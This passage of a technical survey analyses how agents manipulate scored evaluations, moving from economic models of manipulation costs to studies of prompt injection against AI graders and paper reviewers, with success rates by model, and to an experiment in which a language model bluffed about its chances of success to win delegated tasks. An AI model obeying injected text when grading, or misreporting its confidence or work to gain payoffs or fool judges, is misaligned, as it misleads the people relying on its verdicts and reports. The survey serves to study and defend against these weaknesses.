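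With many inputs, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld find the rule by repeating two steps: identify the plausible cost that is worst for the current weights, then adjust the weights to do better under that cost. Instead of counting errors directly, they use a smoother measure,

max{0, 1 − y(β·x + u*‖β‖\*)},

where y is 1 for acceptable inputs and −1 for others, β·x is the score of the unaltered input, and ‖β‖\* is the dual norm. The measure treats every agent as if it raised its score by the maximum amount. The cost enters only through the dual norm, so the first step is a search over a single number. Adding a penalty proportional to the dual norm makes the problem convex, which means that the second step cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The guarantee covers only costs on the evaluator's list. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would decline gradually for costs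 slightly off the list, at least if they vary smoothly, but leave this open.

A flat cost technically fits the framework, but u* is then zero if the cost exceeds the benefit and unlimited if it does not. An evaluator who knows only that the flat cost is between 0.95 and 1.05 cannot find a pass mark that guarantees more than half of the verdicts will be correct.

Random approval, which Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do not consider, works much better here. The evaluator can approve all scores of 5 or more and a random 5% of the rest. An agent below 5 then gains only 0.95 by manipulating, so nobody profits from manipulation at any flat cost in the range, and 97.5% of verdicts are correct. If the flat cost is 0.94, however, every agent below 5 manipulates and half of the verdicts are wrong again. The evaluator therefore needs a reliable lower bound on the flat cost.

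### Correcting a score or relying on it less

Many evaluators use a score to set an amount rather than to reach a verdict. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies Medicare Advantage, an American programme in which the government pays private insurers more for patients with more or worse recorded diagnoses. Insurers respond by recording more diagnoses. In the paper's model, a prediction is a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, and manipulation has a quadratic cost that is the same for every insurer. All insurers therefore inflate their inputs by the same amount, and a government that knew the cost could subtract the inflation without losing accuracy.

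With one input of weight θ, manipulation inflates the prediction by Kθ², where K measures how easily insurers can manipulate the input. The weight is squared because a larger weight gives insurers more reason to inflate the input and also makes each inflated unit add more to the prediction. Suppose the best weight without manipulation is 1, and the government knows only that K is between 0.5 and 2.5. Kaur and colleagues compare the first two rules in the table. The third rule combines them, and its values follow from the same formula.

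| Rule | Weight | Constant subtracted | Worst added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the middle estimate of K | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shrink the weight only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Shrink and correct | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Shrinking the weight is safer than correcting the constant because halving the weight cuts the inflation to a quarter, whatever K is. A correction fully removes the inflation only if the estimate of K is right.

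Dropping an uncertain input can work even better than shrinking its weight if another input carries nearly the same information. Kaur and colleagues add a second input that has a correlation of 0.98 with the first and is known to be hard to manipulate. Shrinking the weights on both inputs gives a worst added error of 0.24, while dropping the first and shrinking the weight on the second gives 0.17.

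Kaur and colleagues nevertheless warn against dropping inputs just because they are easy to manipulate. They simulated inflated diagnoses using realistic patient data and real payment weights, and compared several ways of choosing among 30 diagnoses. Shrinking the weights and keeping 25 diagnoses led to about 40% less error after manipulation than shrinking the weights and keeping all 30. The 25-diagnosis rule also did better than a proposed policy of excluding the groups of diagnoses that insurers inflate most, even though it kept all six of those groups that occurred in the data. An input that is easy to manipulate may still predict something that no other input does. The simulated insurers responded exactly as the model assumes, so the comparison does not test whether real insurers would.

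### Scores that mix quality with gaming ability

Inflation is harder to subtract when agents differ in how much they inflate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give each agent a natural action η, which is what the evaluator wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The agent presents

x = η + mβγ,

where β is the weight the evaluator puts on x and m measures how manipulable x is for everyone. This response is optimal if manipulation has a quadratic cost that is lower for agents with more gaming ability.

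For example, one agent might have a natural score of 4 and a gaming ability of 3, and another a natural score of 6 and a gaming ability of 1. If m and β are both 1, each presents a score of 7 and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. If the evaluator halves the weight, they present 5.5 and 6.5, so the agent with the higher natural score also presents the higher score. If both had the same gaming ability, their scores would differ by 2 at any weight, and the evaluator could subtract the shared inflation.

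In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, η and γ are uncorrelated, each has variance 1, and m is 1. The average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴ if the evaluator also subtracts the average inflation.

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 |
| 1 (ignore manipulation) | 1.00 |

The best weight and the smallest error are the same as in the insurance example with shrinking and correction. In both cases, the part of the inflation that the evaluator cannot predict grows with the square of the weight. The calculation is the same whether this part comes from uncertainty about a cost that all agents share or from differences between agents.

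An evaluator that repeatedly re-estimates the weight from the latest manipulated data arrives at the fixed point of 0.68. That weight fits the resulting data best, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm to the fit, while the reduced manipulation improves the data by a larger amount. The lower weight is hard to maintain because once agents have adapted to 0.59, the best fit to their data would be 0.74, and an evaluator that retrains on recent submissions will tend to drift back to the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik expect the same of competing colleges, because a college that used test scores less than the data justified would only put itself at a disadvantage.

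Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) finds that as agents gain more from high actions, their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Showing the actions to additional observers can also leave existing observers with worse information. A score that works well for one journal might therefore become less reliable once funders and employers start to use it.

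The case for a lower weight depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses, in which case a college is partly looking for gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik show that if gaming ability matters enough to the evaluator, the best weight is above the fixed point, not below it.

Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the analysis to several inputs. An intermediary combines them into one score, as a credit bureau does, and a decision-maker sees only the score. If every agent is equally able to distort each input, the decision-maker could simply look at all the inputs and lose nothing. If agents differ, the best linear score generally gives some inputs less weight than the decision-maker would choose after seeing them, and others more. In the case Ball analyses input by input, the underweighting is strongest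 where

σ_ε³/σ_δ

is smallest. Here σ_ε measures how imprecisely the undistorted input reflects quality, and σ_δ measures how much agents differ in their ability to distort it. The extra weight on other inputs keeps the score correct on average, so the decision-maker has no reason to adjust it.

This arrangement works only because the decision-maker cannot see the separate inputs. If an AI grader showed an editor its marks for each criterion, the editor could reweight them, and authors would anticipate this. Ball also finds that less information is lost if the decision-maker can commit to a rule in advance, as the evaluator in the running example does. When errors are uncorrelated, the committed rule gives every input less weight than the best score does.

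Frankel and Kartik conclude that an evaluator should reduce the weight most on the inputs that are easiest to manipulate. Ball's result implies that the evaluator should lower an input's weight when agents differ widely in how much they can inflate it. If everyone can inflate the input equally, the inflation is predictable and the weight doesn't need to be reduced.

### Does a lower weight help against a flat cost?

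None of these models of weights includes a flat cost, but a simple case shows that the advice can still hold when there is one. Suppose an evaluator awards funding in proportion to a score, natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each point of funding is worth 0.1 to the agent. A prompt injection always raises the score to 10, at a flat cost of 0.3. With a weight of 1 on the score, every agent below 7 uses the injection. Even after the evaluator subtracts the average inflation, the average squared error is 11.7, compared with 8.3 if everyone got the same amount. With a weight of 0.3, the injection never gains an agent more than it costs, so nobody uses it and the error falls to 4.1.

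Lowering the weight of a criterion that can be manipulated helps less under a pass mark, because a small increase in the total score can still win the whole prize. Suppose an injection affects only the mark for style, which runs from 0 to 10 and has a weight of 0.1. The injection can add at most 1 point to the total, so it helps only agents who are at most 1 point below the pass mark. Shifting weight between criteria achieves nothing if the injection raises the marks for every criterion at once, which may well happen when one language model marks them all from the same text.

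### One pass mark for agents with different costs

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups, one of which can manipulate at lower cost. In college admissions, for example, some applicants can afford courses that raise their test scores without preparing them any better for college. The evaluator knows both groups' costs but must apply the same rule to everyone, so Hardt and colleagues' nearly perfect rule is unavailable even if both groups have separable costs.

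Each group has a pass mark that would let the evaluator judge all its members correctly, and this mark is higher for the low-cost group. Hu and colleagues prove that any sensible mark lies between the two. The evaluator then wrongly accepts some low-cost agents, wrongly rejects some high-cost agents, or both, and makes no other errors.

Suppose manipulation costs half of the agents in the running example 0.5 per point and the other half 1 per point. The marks that suit these two groups are 7 and 6, respectively. The table gives the errors as shares of all submissions.

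| Pass mark | Low-cost agents wrongly accepted | High-cost agents wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 0 |
| 6.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 0 | 5% |

The total is 5% at every mark in the range, so the evaluator cannot choose between marks on accuracy. Hu and colleagues show that some marks are more accurate than others when the cost of a point varies along the scale, assuming that the groups are the same size, quality is spread evenly and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. If points near the top cost more, the highest mark in the range is the most accurate, and all the errors at that mark are rejections of qualified agents from the high-cost group. If points near the top cost less, the lowest mark is the most accurate. Hu and colleagues also find cases in which subsidizing the high-cost group leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the evaluator.

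When a score combines several inputs, changing the weights can bring the two marks closer together. If costs simply add up, an agent puts all its effort into the input with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Suppose a test score costs one group 0.5 per point and the other 1, while coursework costs both groups 1. With equal weights of 1, an agent who bears a cost of 1 can add 2 points to its total in the first group and 1 point in the second. Halving the weight on the test lets both add 1 point, so a single mark can allow for both groups' manipulation. The evaluator has to balance this benefit against the information it loses if the test predicts quality well.

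A flat-cost route may be available to only some agents. Suppose 10% of agents can use an injection that always works and costs 0.3, while manipulation costs the others 0.5 per point. No pass mark on the scale keeps the 10% out, so the evaluator should set the mark at 7, which is right for everyone else. Half of the 10% have unacceptable work, so 5% of all verdicts are wrong. Random approval could deter the injection, but when the injection costs 0.3, at most 65% of verdicts would be right. Random approval is therefore better than a mark of 7 only if more than 70% of agents can use the injection.

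Mistakes about a flat cost also do less damage when the cost differs between agents, because agents don't all start manipulating at the same point. Suppose flat costs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 across agents, regardless of quality. With a pass mark of 5, half of the agents below the mark manipulate, and 75% of verdicts are correct. If every agent's cost is 0.1 lower than the evaluator believes, 60% of those below the mark manipulate and 70% of verdicts are correct, so the mistake makes another 5% of verdicts wrong, as it did with the slope. But acceptance below the mark now depends only on an agent's flat cost, so the worst work is accepted as often as work just below the mark.

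## What prompt-injection tests on AI graders and reviewers show

A prompt injection could make the cost of manipulating an AI evaluator the same regardless of the gap between true quality and target score, but only if it closes a large gap as reliably as a small one. That depends on how the evaluating model reacts to the injection. Several research groups have had models grade papers with and without an injection and compared the scores.

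### Four tests

Wanjura and colleagues had each model grade each of their 144 papers ten times unaltered and ten times with each of six injections, for about 40,000 gradings in all. The injections raised grades by an average of 2.6 percentage points on three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and by nearly 20 percentage points on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. They barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's grades, but some raised Gemini 3 Pro's grades for the longer research papers by more than 10 percentage points. The frontier models' comments mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials, so a teacher reading them would rarely learn that a student had tried one.

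In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025). For each model, they took the papers whose unaltered versions it scored below 8 out of 10, then counted how many scored higher after an injection and how many reached 8, which they treat as the level for acceptance. On GPT-4o-mini, 67.7% of these papers scored higher and 67.3% reached 8. On GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, 9.5% scored higher and 1.8% reached 8.

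*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, reports a test on 1,441 papers. A general injection raised GPT-5-mini's average rating only from 6.86 to 7.21 and never produced a 10. A more targeted injection produced a 10 in 30% of cases with GPT-5-mini and nearly 57% with GPT-4o-mini.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 ICLR 2024 submissions and counted a rating of 6 or more as acceptance. GPT-5-mini accepted 54% of the papers unaltered and 100% with an injection. Six other models already accepted between 85% and 99% of the unaltered papers, so an injection could raise their acceptance rates only a little. Human reviewers gave a positive rating 43% of the time. Four of those six models were still vulnerable, since an injection designed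 to lower the rating cut their acceptance to zero. The remaining three models hardly reacted to injections in either direction, but more than half of their ratings were not on the conference's scale. Keuper suspects that models which follow instructions poorly also follow injected ones poorly.

Results for GPT-5-mini vary widely between studies. Keuper's injection got every paper accepted, while the general injection in Zhu and colleagues' test added a third of a point. In the test by Li, Xiong and colleagues, about 15% of low-scoring papers received a higher score and 8% reached a score of 8. The studies used different injections and different standards for acceptance. Zhu and colleagues also gave the model a reference paper for each rating and told it to be critical. The choice of injection alone can change the result. When Li, Xiong and colleagues tried five injections on Gemini-3-Flash,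 the share of low-scoring ICLR 2023 papers that reached 8 ranged from 32% to 100%. A success rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, injection and review instructions. An author who can test several injections in advance will do better than the average over all of them.

The newest model in these four tests dates from May 2026, and no published injection test seems to cover graders built on newer models.

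### Break-even costs

For an author who has no other way to pass, an injection breaks even when its cost equals its success rate times the benefit of passing. The table uses a pass mark of 8 and pools results from the three conferences in the test by Li, Xiong and colleagues.

| Model | Low-scoring papers that rose | Low-scoring papers that reached 8 | Break-even cost (benefit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
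| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74% | 66% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% | 56% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45% | 44% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 3% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 1.8% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The study's text gives 70.9% for Gemini-3-Flash instead of 66%, but 70.9% cannot be the pooled result because it is higher than the study's figure for any of the three conferences. Using 70.9% would make the break-even cost 0.71.

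An injection takes very little effort to write. If that effort were the only cost, it might well fall below the break-even cost of 0.02, or a fiftieth of what an accepted paper is worth to its author. Trying would then be worthwhile even against GPT-5.4, and only the risk of getting caught could deter the author.

A low success rate protects the verdicts even when it doesn't deter anyone. Suppose that in the running example, with a pass mark of 5 and restyling at 0.5 per point, an injection costs 0.01. If it works 1.8% of the time, nearly all agents with work below 3 will try it, but so few will succeed that almost 80% of verdicts will be correct, about the same as without injections. If it works 66% of the time, agents with work below 4.3 will use it, and only 65% of verdicts will be correct.

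These calculations assume the same success rate for every paper below the pass mark. If the rate is lower for worse papers, their break-even cost is lower than the table shows, and the break-even cost for nearly acceptable papers is higher.

### Large jumps and small nudges

If an injection makes the model accept a paper whatever its original score, passing takes the same effort at every score. If it only raises the score a little, a paper at 6 might pass, but a paper at 3 would still fail.

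In tests by Li, Xiong and colleagues, 319 low-scoring papers received higher scores on GPT-4o-mini, and 317 of them reached 8. This looks like a jump to acceptance that takes the same effort whatever the paper's starting score. On GPT-5.4, 80 papers rose but only 15 reached 8, which looks more like small nudges or random variation.

Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that a model either obeys an injection or ignores it. When they repeated the same injection three, five, seven or nine times in a paper, the average rating stayed between 7.25 and 7.29. If models do respond this way, an author who has inserted one injection gains nothing by trying harder. This fits a cost that doesn't grow with the gap between true quality and target score, but it doesn't establish that models obey as often when the paper is bad.

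Tests of prompt injection on AI graders need to measure how much scores rise, as well as how often. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of injection on five grading models, using 30 questions with 100 real student answers each. On average, 56.9% of attempts raised the score. One kind of injection succeeded between 84% and 91% of the time on Gemini-3-Flash across all four sets of questions, but its average gain ranged from 20% to 76% of the available marks. A student who needed half the marks could hardly rely on this injection for the set with the smallest average gain, but would probably pass with it on the set with the largest.

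An injection can also lower a student's score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant grader in this test, with success rates below 10% for two of the three kinds of injection. On some question sets, these injections lowered the average score it gave by 6% to 8% of the available marks. That hurts a student who would have passed without the injection, but not one who would have failed anyway.

In a small test by Karjus and colleagues, an injection raised GPT-4.1's score for all 100 ninth-grade essays. The gains ranged from 2 to 16 points out of 27, with an average of 6.43. If these gains do not depend on the original score, an essay 2 points short of a pass mark would pass, one 6 points short would have a fair chance, and one 17 points short would have no chance. The cost of passing would then depend on the gap.

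Some AI judges reward even answers with no content, where the gap between true quality and target score is widest. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites research in which systems that always gave the same fixed output won surprisingly often on some automatic benchmarks.

### Steps on a coarse scale

The contrast between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 is less informative than it looks, partly because of the conferences' rating scales. ICLR allows only the ratings 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so any increase from 6 takes a paper to at least 8. Even the smallest possible increase therefore looks the same as a jump to acceptance.

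The missing 7 on the ICLR scale cannot explain the whole pattern. NeurIPS 2022 used every whole number from 1 to 10, and on GPT-4o-mini 96.4% of the low-scoring NeurIPS papers still rose and 94.1% reached 8. But GPT-4o-mini had already given 72% of the NeurIPS papers an 8 or more, and many of the others may have started at 7, only one point short. Li, Xiong and colleagues do not report how far below 8 the papers started, so a rise to 8 could be a gain of anywhere from one point to seven.

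The coarse scale may have affected the GPT-5.4 results too. Of the 15 papers that reached 8 on that model, 13 came from ICLR 2023, where 8.0% of low-scoring papers rose and 4.9% reached 8. At NeurIPS, 13.0% rose but only 0.3% reached 8. The scale does not fully explain these results either, because ICLR 2025 used the same one and only 0.4% of its low-scoring papers reached 8.

The targeted injection in Zhu and colleagues' test has the same weakness. GPT-5-mini never gave a 10 without an injection, so the 10s it gave in 30% of cases with one were probably not due to chance. But it had already given half of the ICLR papers an 8, and the next rating up is 10, so all the ICLR papers that got a 10 could have moved by a single step.

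Keuper's result for GPT-5-mini is better evidence that the cost does not depend on the gap. The model rejected 46% of the papers without the injection and none with it, so the success rate was the same for every gap in the sample. The most effective injection on Gemini-3-Flash had the same result at the stricter standard of 8. The strength of this evidence depends on how bad the worst papers were. If nearly all of Keuper's rejected papers were at 5, they needed only one step to reach 6, and the result would be weak evidence about papers at 1 or 3.

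### Scores that would have risen anyway

A model that grades the same paper twice may give it two different scores. Papers selected for a low first score will include some that scored low by chance, and these will tend to score higher the second time even if nobody alters them, an effect called regression to the mean.

GPT-5.4 scored 9.5% of papers higher after the injection, but a little variation between gradings is enough to produce a similar figure. Suppose a model gives each paper its usual score 90% of the time, one step higher 5% of the time and one step lower 5% of the time. If it grades unaltered papers twice, about 9% will score higher the second time.

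Li, Xiong and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero. They caution that results may still vary slightly between runs, but they don't report grading the unaltered papers a second time to measure that variation. They also count only the scores that rose. If the injection had no effect on GPT-5.4, scores should fall about as often as they rise across all the papers, so counting both would help distinguish a weak effect from none.

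Recent models still give different scores when they regrade the same answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two models graded identical answers repeatedly. The standard deviation of 5.6 Luna's scores was 0.080 of full marks at low reasoning effort and 0.038 at high effort. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 0.038 at low effort and 0.026 at high effort. On a 10-point scale, these deviations are about 0.3 to 0.8 points, at least as large as the average effect of an injection on the frontier models that Wanjura and colleagues tested. Wanjura and colleagues could detect such a small effect only because they graded every paper many times in each condition.

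Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had models rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions without changing the scientific content. For each of six aspects of style, such as how boldly the paper claims novelty, one version strengthened it and another weakened it. Five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated the results. Low original scores tended to rise and high ones tended to fall, which is the pattern regression to the mean would produce. The direction of the rewriting mattered most for papers in between. A study that tested only the strengthened versions of low-scoring papers would have attributed to style some of the rise that any rewriting, or perhaps just regrading, would have produced.

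An injection test could use a similar control by adding harmless text of the same length to some papers. The difference between the two groups would then be due to the injection's content.

### What an average hides

Averages include falls as well as rises, but they do not show how the change is spread across papers. The average rise of a quarter of a point on the frontier models Wanjura and colleagues tested could mean that one paper in 20 gains 5 points and the rest gain nothing.

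Prompt injection can change individual scores a lot even when the average change is small. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on papers with injections and measured the effect on each system's own scores and on scores that a separate AI judge derived from the reviews. The system with the smallest average change had standard deviations of 1.85 and 2.46 points on these two measures. When that system's developers read the reviews, they found that the injection had strongly influenced every system. *RubricReviewer* (2026) compares systems only by their average shift, which ranged from 0.02 to 1.03 points. Its own system had the smallest shift, but an average of 0.02 could mean that most scores hardly moved or that large rises and falls cancelled out.

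Even a large and consistent rise in score might not change whether a journal or conference accepts the paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, distinguishes between these two effects. If the score changes while the scientific content stays the same, the evaluator is sensitive to something other than content. The change alone doesn't show whether the venue's decision would change too, or whether the new text was manipulative or just clearer. This second question is a serious problem for tests that reword a paper, but it hardly arises for injections, because they explain nothing about the research.

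### Do worse papers take more effort to get through?

The distance assumption predicts that a paper further below the pass mark will be harder to raise above it. None of the injection tests above reports success rates by starting score, so none tests this prediction directly. The closest evidence again comes from rewording.

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the abstracts of 80 papers that two conferences had rejected. Over five rounds, a search program generated new versions, had an AI reviewer score them, and kept the highest-scoring ones. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the average of eight reviews rose by a statistically significant amount. They grouped the papers by the AI reviewer's original rating.

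| Original AI rating | Success rate | Average gain when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | More than 50% | At least 1.25 points |
| From 4 to just under 7 | Less than 30% | About 0.75 points |

The worse papers gained more points, but not enough to make up for their larger gap. If the pass mark is 6, a paper at 3 that gains 1.25 points still fails, while a paper at 5.5 that gains 0.75 points passes. For the cost of passing to be the same for every paper, the gain would have to grow by a full point for each extra point of gap, and here it grows much more slowly. The figures are therefore consistent with the distance assumption, though the cost seems to rise less steeply for papers that start lower. Some individual reviews jumped from 3 to 6, so a bad paper that needed only one favourable review would have a better chance than the averages suggest.

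Part of the difference may also be an artefact of grouping papers by the AI reviewer's own scores. Some papers in the low group probably scored below their true quality. Averaging eight reviews removes most of the random variation, but not a consistent bias against a paper's style. If rewriting an abstract overcomes such a bias, the score moves closer to the paper's true quality, and the gap between true quality and target score was smaller than it seemed.

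Each standard attempt took about 5 minutes and $1, whatever the paper's rating, because the program always ran for the same number of rounds. For one paper that had resisted the standard attempt, Li, Zhang and colleagues spent about 17 times as much. The standard budget had raised its rating by about half a point, and the larger budget raised it by roughly another point. Tripling the gain therefore multiplied the cost by about 17, whereas a quadratic cost would have multiplied it by 9. This is a direct observation of cost rising with the distance covered, but a single paper is weak evidence.

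Li, Wang and colleagues also had models rewrite the same papers several times in succession, and the gains shrank after the second pass. Feedback from an AI reviewer did not consistently help more than another pass without feedback. When the rewrites aimed to increase all six aspects of style at once, ratings rose substantially for papers rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 but hardly at all for those rewritten by GPT-5.5.

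Extra effort seems to help injections even less. Repeating an injection made almost no difference in Zhu and colleagues' test and no consistent difference in a later one by Li, Xiong and colleagues. Li, Filippov and colleagues had a second model refine an injection over several rounds, using the scores as feedback, but the refined versions worked less well than ones written by hand. Rewording thus seems to take increasing effort for each additional point, while an injection seems to take a fixed amount of effort for an uncertain gain. For an author who can use both, an injection limits the effort needed to close a large gap, provided that it works often enough on bad papers.

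### An experiment that would measure the cost directly

Apart from these few variations in effort, the tests fix what the manipulator does and measure how far the score moves. A cost function answers the opposite question: how much must the manipulator give up to move the score by a given amount? An experiment could measure this as follows:

1. Collect papers of widely varying quality and have several experts mark each one, to estimate its true quality. Have the AI evaluator grade every unaltered paper many times, to measure its bias and its random variation.
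2. Assign pass marks at random, so that the same paper has a gap of 1 in some trials and 4 in others. Otherwise, papers with large gaps would also be worse papers, and any difference in cost might be due to something else about them.
3. Pay participants, who could be people or AI agents, for each paper that passes. Let them choose how to manipulate the evaluator, and record the time, money and number of attempts they use.
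4. When a participant gives up, record how much they had already spent. Leaving these cases out would make large gaps look cheaper to close than they are, because only the easy successes would remain.
5. Repeat the experiment with a larger payment. Under a linear cost, doubling the payment should double the largest gap that participants try to close. Under a flat cost, participants should attempt either every gap or none, and the payment should affect only which of these they do.

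If cost depends on distance, spending should rise with the gap. If cost is flat, spending should be the same for a gap of 1 as for a gap of 4. If participants switch from rewording to injections when the gap gets large, spending should rise and then level off. The last two patterns look alike after the switch, so the experiment needs several small gaps as well as large ones.

An attempt to reach the pass mark should count as successful only if the altered paper passes a fresh grading. A participant who resubmits the same paper until it gets a lucky score is exploiting random variation in the evaluator's scores, and would probably succeed sooner when the gap is small even if the manipulation did nothing. A control group that can resubmit papers but not alter them would show how much of the apparent success comes from luck.

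A first version could leave out human participants and use the search program from Li, Zhang and colleagues, running it until a paper reached its assigned pass mark instead of stopping after five rounds. With 80 papers, three pass marks for each and a limit of $17 per run, this would cost at most about $4,000, compared with the more than $29,000 that Li, Wang and colleagues spent on model use for their rewording test. These runs would measure only the cost of rewording, so comparing it with injections would require a second set of runs in which both methods were available.

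The largest part of the real cost would be harder to reproduce in an experiment. A participant risks at most a payment, while a researcher who submits a manipulated paper risks a retraction and a damaged reputation. The experimenters could fine participants whenever a checker found a manipulation, and record whether the checker caught bad papers more often than good ones. If so, the expected fine would rise with the gap between a paper's true quality and its target score.

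## Whether language models respond to costs as the models assume

The pass marks in the running example depend on the assumption that agents manipulate exactly when the benefit exceeds the cost. Researchers can test this assumption on a language model by giving it the payoffs and recording what it does. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) did so with an agent that earns a fee each time a user hands it a task.

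### Bluffing to win a task

The user can do a task herself, at an effort of 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try it. A finished task is worth 1 to her. The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones. Only the agent knows which kind it faces, and it tells the user one of these two figures. She gains by delegating if she thinks the chance of success is above 60%. She is unsure whether the agent is honest and how often its tasks are easy. She sees whether it succeeds only if she delegates.

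Reporting 85% on a hard task, which Arghal and colleagues call bluffing, takes no effort, but the agent risks failing, losing the user's trust and missing the fee in the second and last round. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the first fee and 1 − δ the weight on the second. If one failure would end the user's trust, while admitting that the task is hard would preserve it, a bluff gains δ and loses 0.85(1 − δ) on average, in units of the fee. Bluffing is therefore profitable when δ is above 0.46.

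Honesty is never an equilibrium, because if agents always told the truth, the user would blame every failure on bad luck and an agent would lose nothing by bluffing. If her trust is robust enough to survive a failure, the agent should bluff on every hard task, whatever δ is. If her trust is fragile, the agent should always bluff when δ is above 0.46 and only some of the time when δ is lower.

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt stated the true chance of success, the user's beliefs and δ, and told the model to maximize its total payoff. The table shows the share of about 2,000 hard tasks on which the model bluffed.

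| User's trust | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust: predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust: measured | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Fragile: predicted average | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Fragile: measured | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| None: measured | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

At a δ of 0.65, the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, under both robust and fragile trust. The language model bluffed on an average of 71.6% of hard tasks and told the truth about the rest. Across all settings, it reported easy tasks truthfully 98% of the time.

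The model bluffed more once δ passed the threshold, but the increase was about as large when trust was robust and a bluff cost nothing at any δ. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the model's beliefs about the user. Before choosing, the model had to state the payoff it expected from each report, and when the two payoffs differed, it chose the report with the larger one 95% of the time. But when the user was certain to act on a high report, the model put the chance that she would at 68% on average. It also expected less than half of the second fee when that fee was safe. The first error keeps the bluffing rate below 1, and the second makes the model respond to δ when it has no reason to.

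This explanation may not extend beyond the particular prompt. Across five ways of asking, the average bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86%. When another prompt asked the model directly what the user would do, it missed most of the lost payoff by not acting on its own prediction. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that language models' choices vary with the game and the wording, and that even strong models sometimes miss the action with the highest payoff. The prompt also told gpt-oss-120b that it was a strategic agent, so the experiment measures how well the model pursues a payoff, not how often it would bluff without being told this.

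The last row of the table fits the theory worst. With no trust, the user should never delegate, so no report should make a difference, but the model bluffed on nearly half of the hard tasks. Some of those bluffs could have been worthwhile, because in half of these settings a user who knew how rarely the model bluffed would have delegated.

Arghal and colleagues also gave the model real mathematics questions and had it estimate its chances of answering correctly. When asked plainly, it was overconfident by 10 percentage points on average. Inside the game, its overconfidence rose to 19 points, and the gap between its stated confidence in right and wrong answers halved. Such misreporting can also benefit a model when the reader is an AI. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that misleading accounts of an agent's work make AI judges wrongly accept more of it.

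### Advice from language models

People may also ask a language model how to respond to a decision rule. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and had three language models advise each person on how to divide effort among attributes such as education and computer skills. It compared the advice with the best response of an agent that maximizes its estimated score minus half the square of its effort. The table gives the average gain in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

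| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The models gave good advice considering that they could not see the decision rule. They could even beat the "best" response, which also accounts for the cost of effort, because they sometimes recommended more effort than the gain justified.

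Language models usually spread effort more evenly than the theory predicts. In hiring, the theoretical best response puts almost everything into computer skills (0.99, with at most 0.13 on anything else). GPT-5 put 0.68 into computer skills and 0.38 into education, and GPT-4o split its effort almost equally between the two. In law school admissions, however, GPT-5 concentrated on the admission test even more than the theory predicts.

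Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable proxy for model-guided behaviour across a population. Loan approval fits that conclusion poorly. In theory, the best response is to take out more real estate loans, which raises the score without making anyone more likely to repay. The models mostly recommended sensible steps such as reducing debt, which barely moved the score. An evaluator who prepared for the theoretical response would be defending against a manipulation that the models did not find, though they might well have found it with access to the scoring rule.

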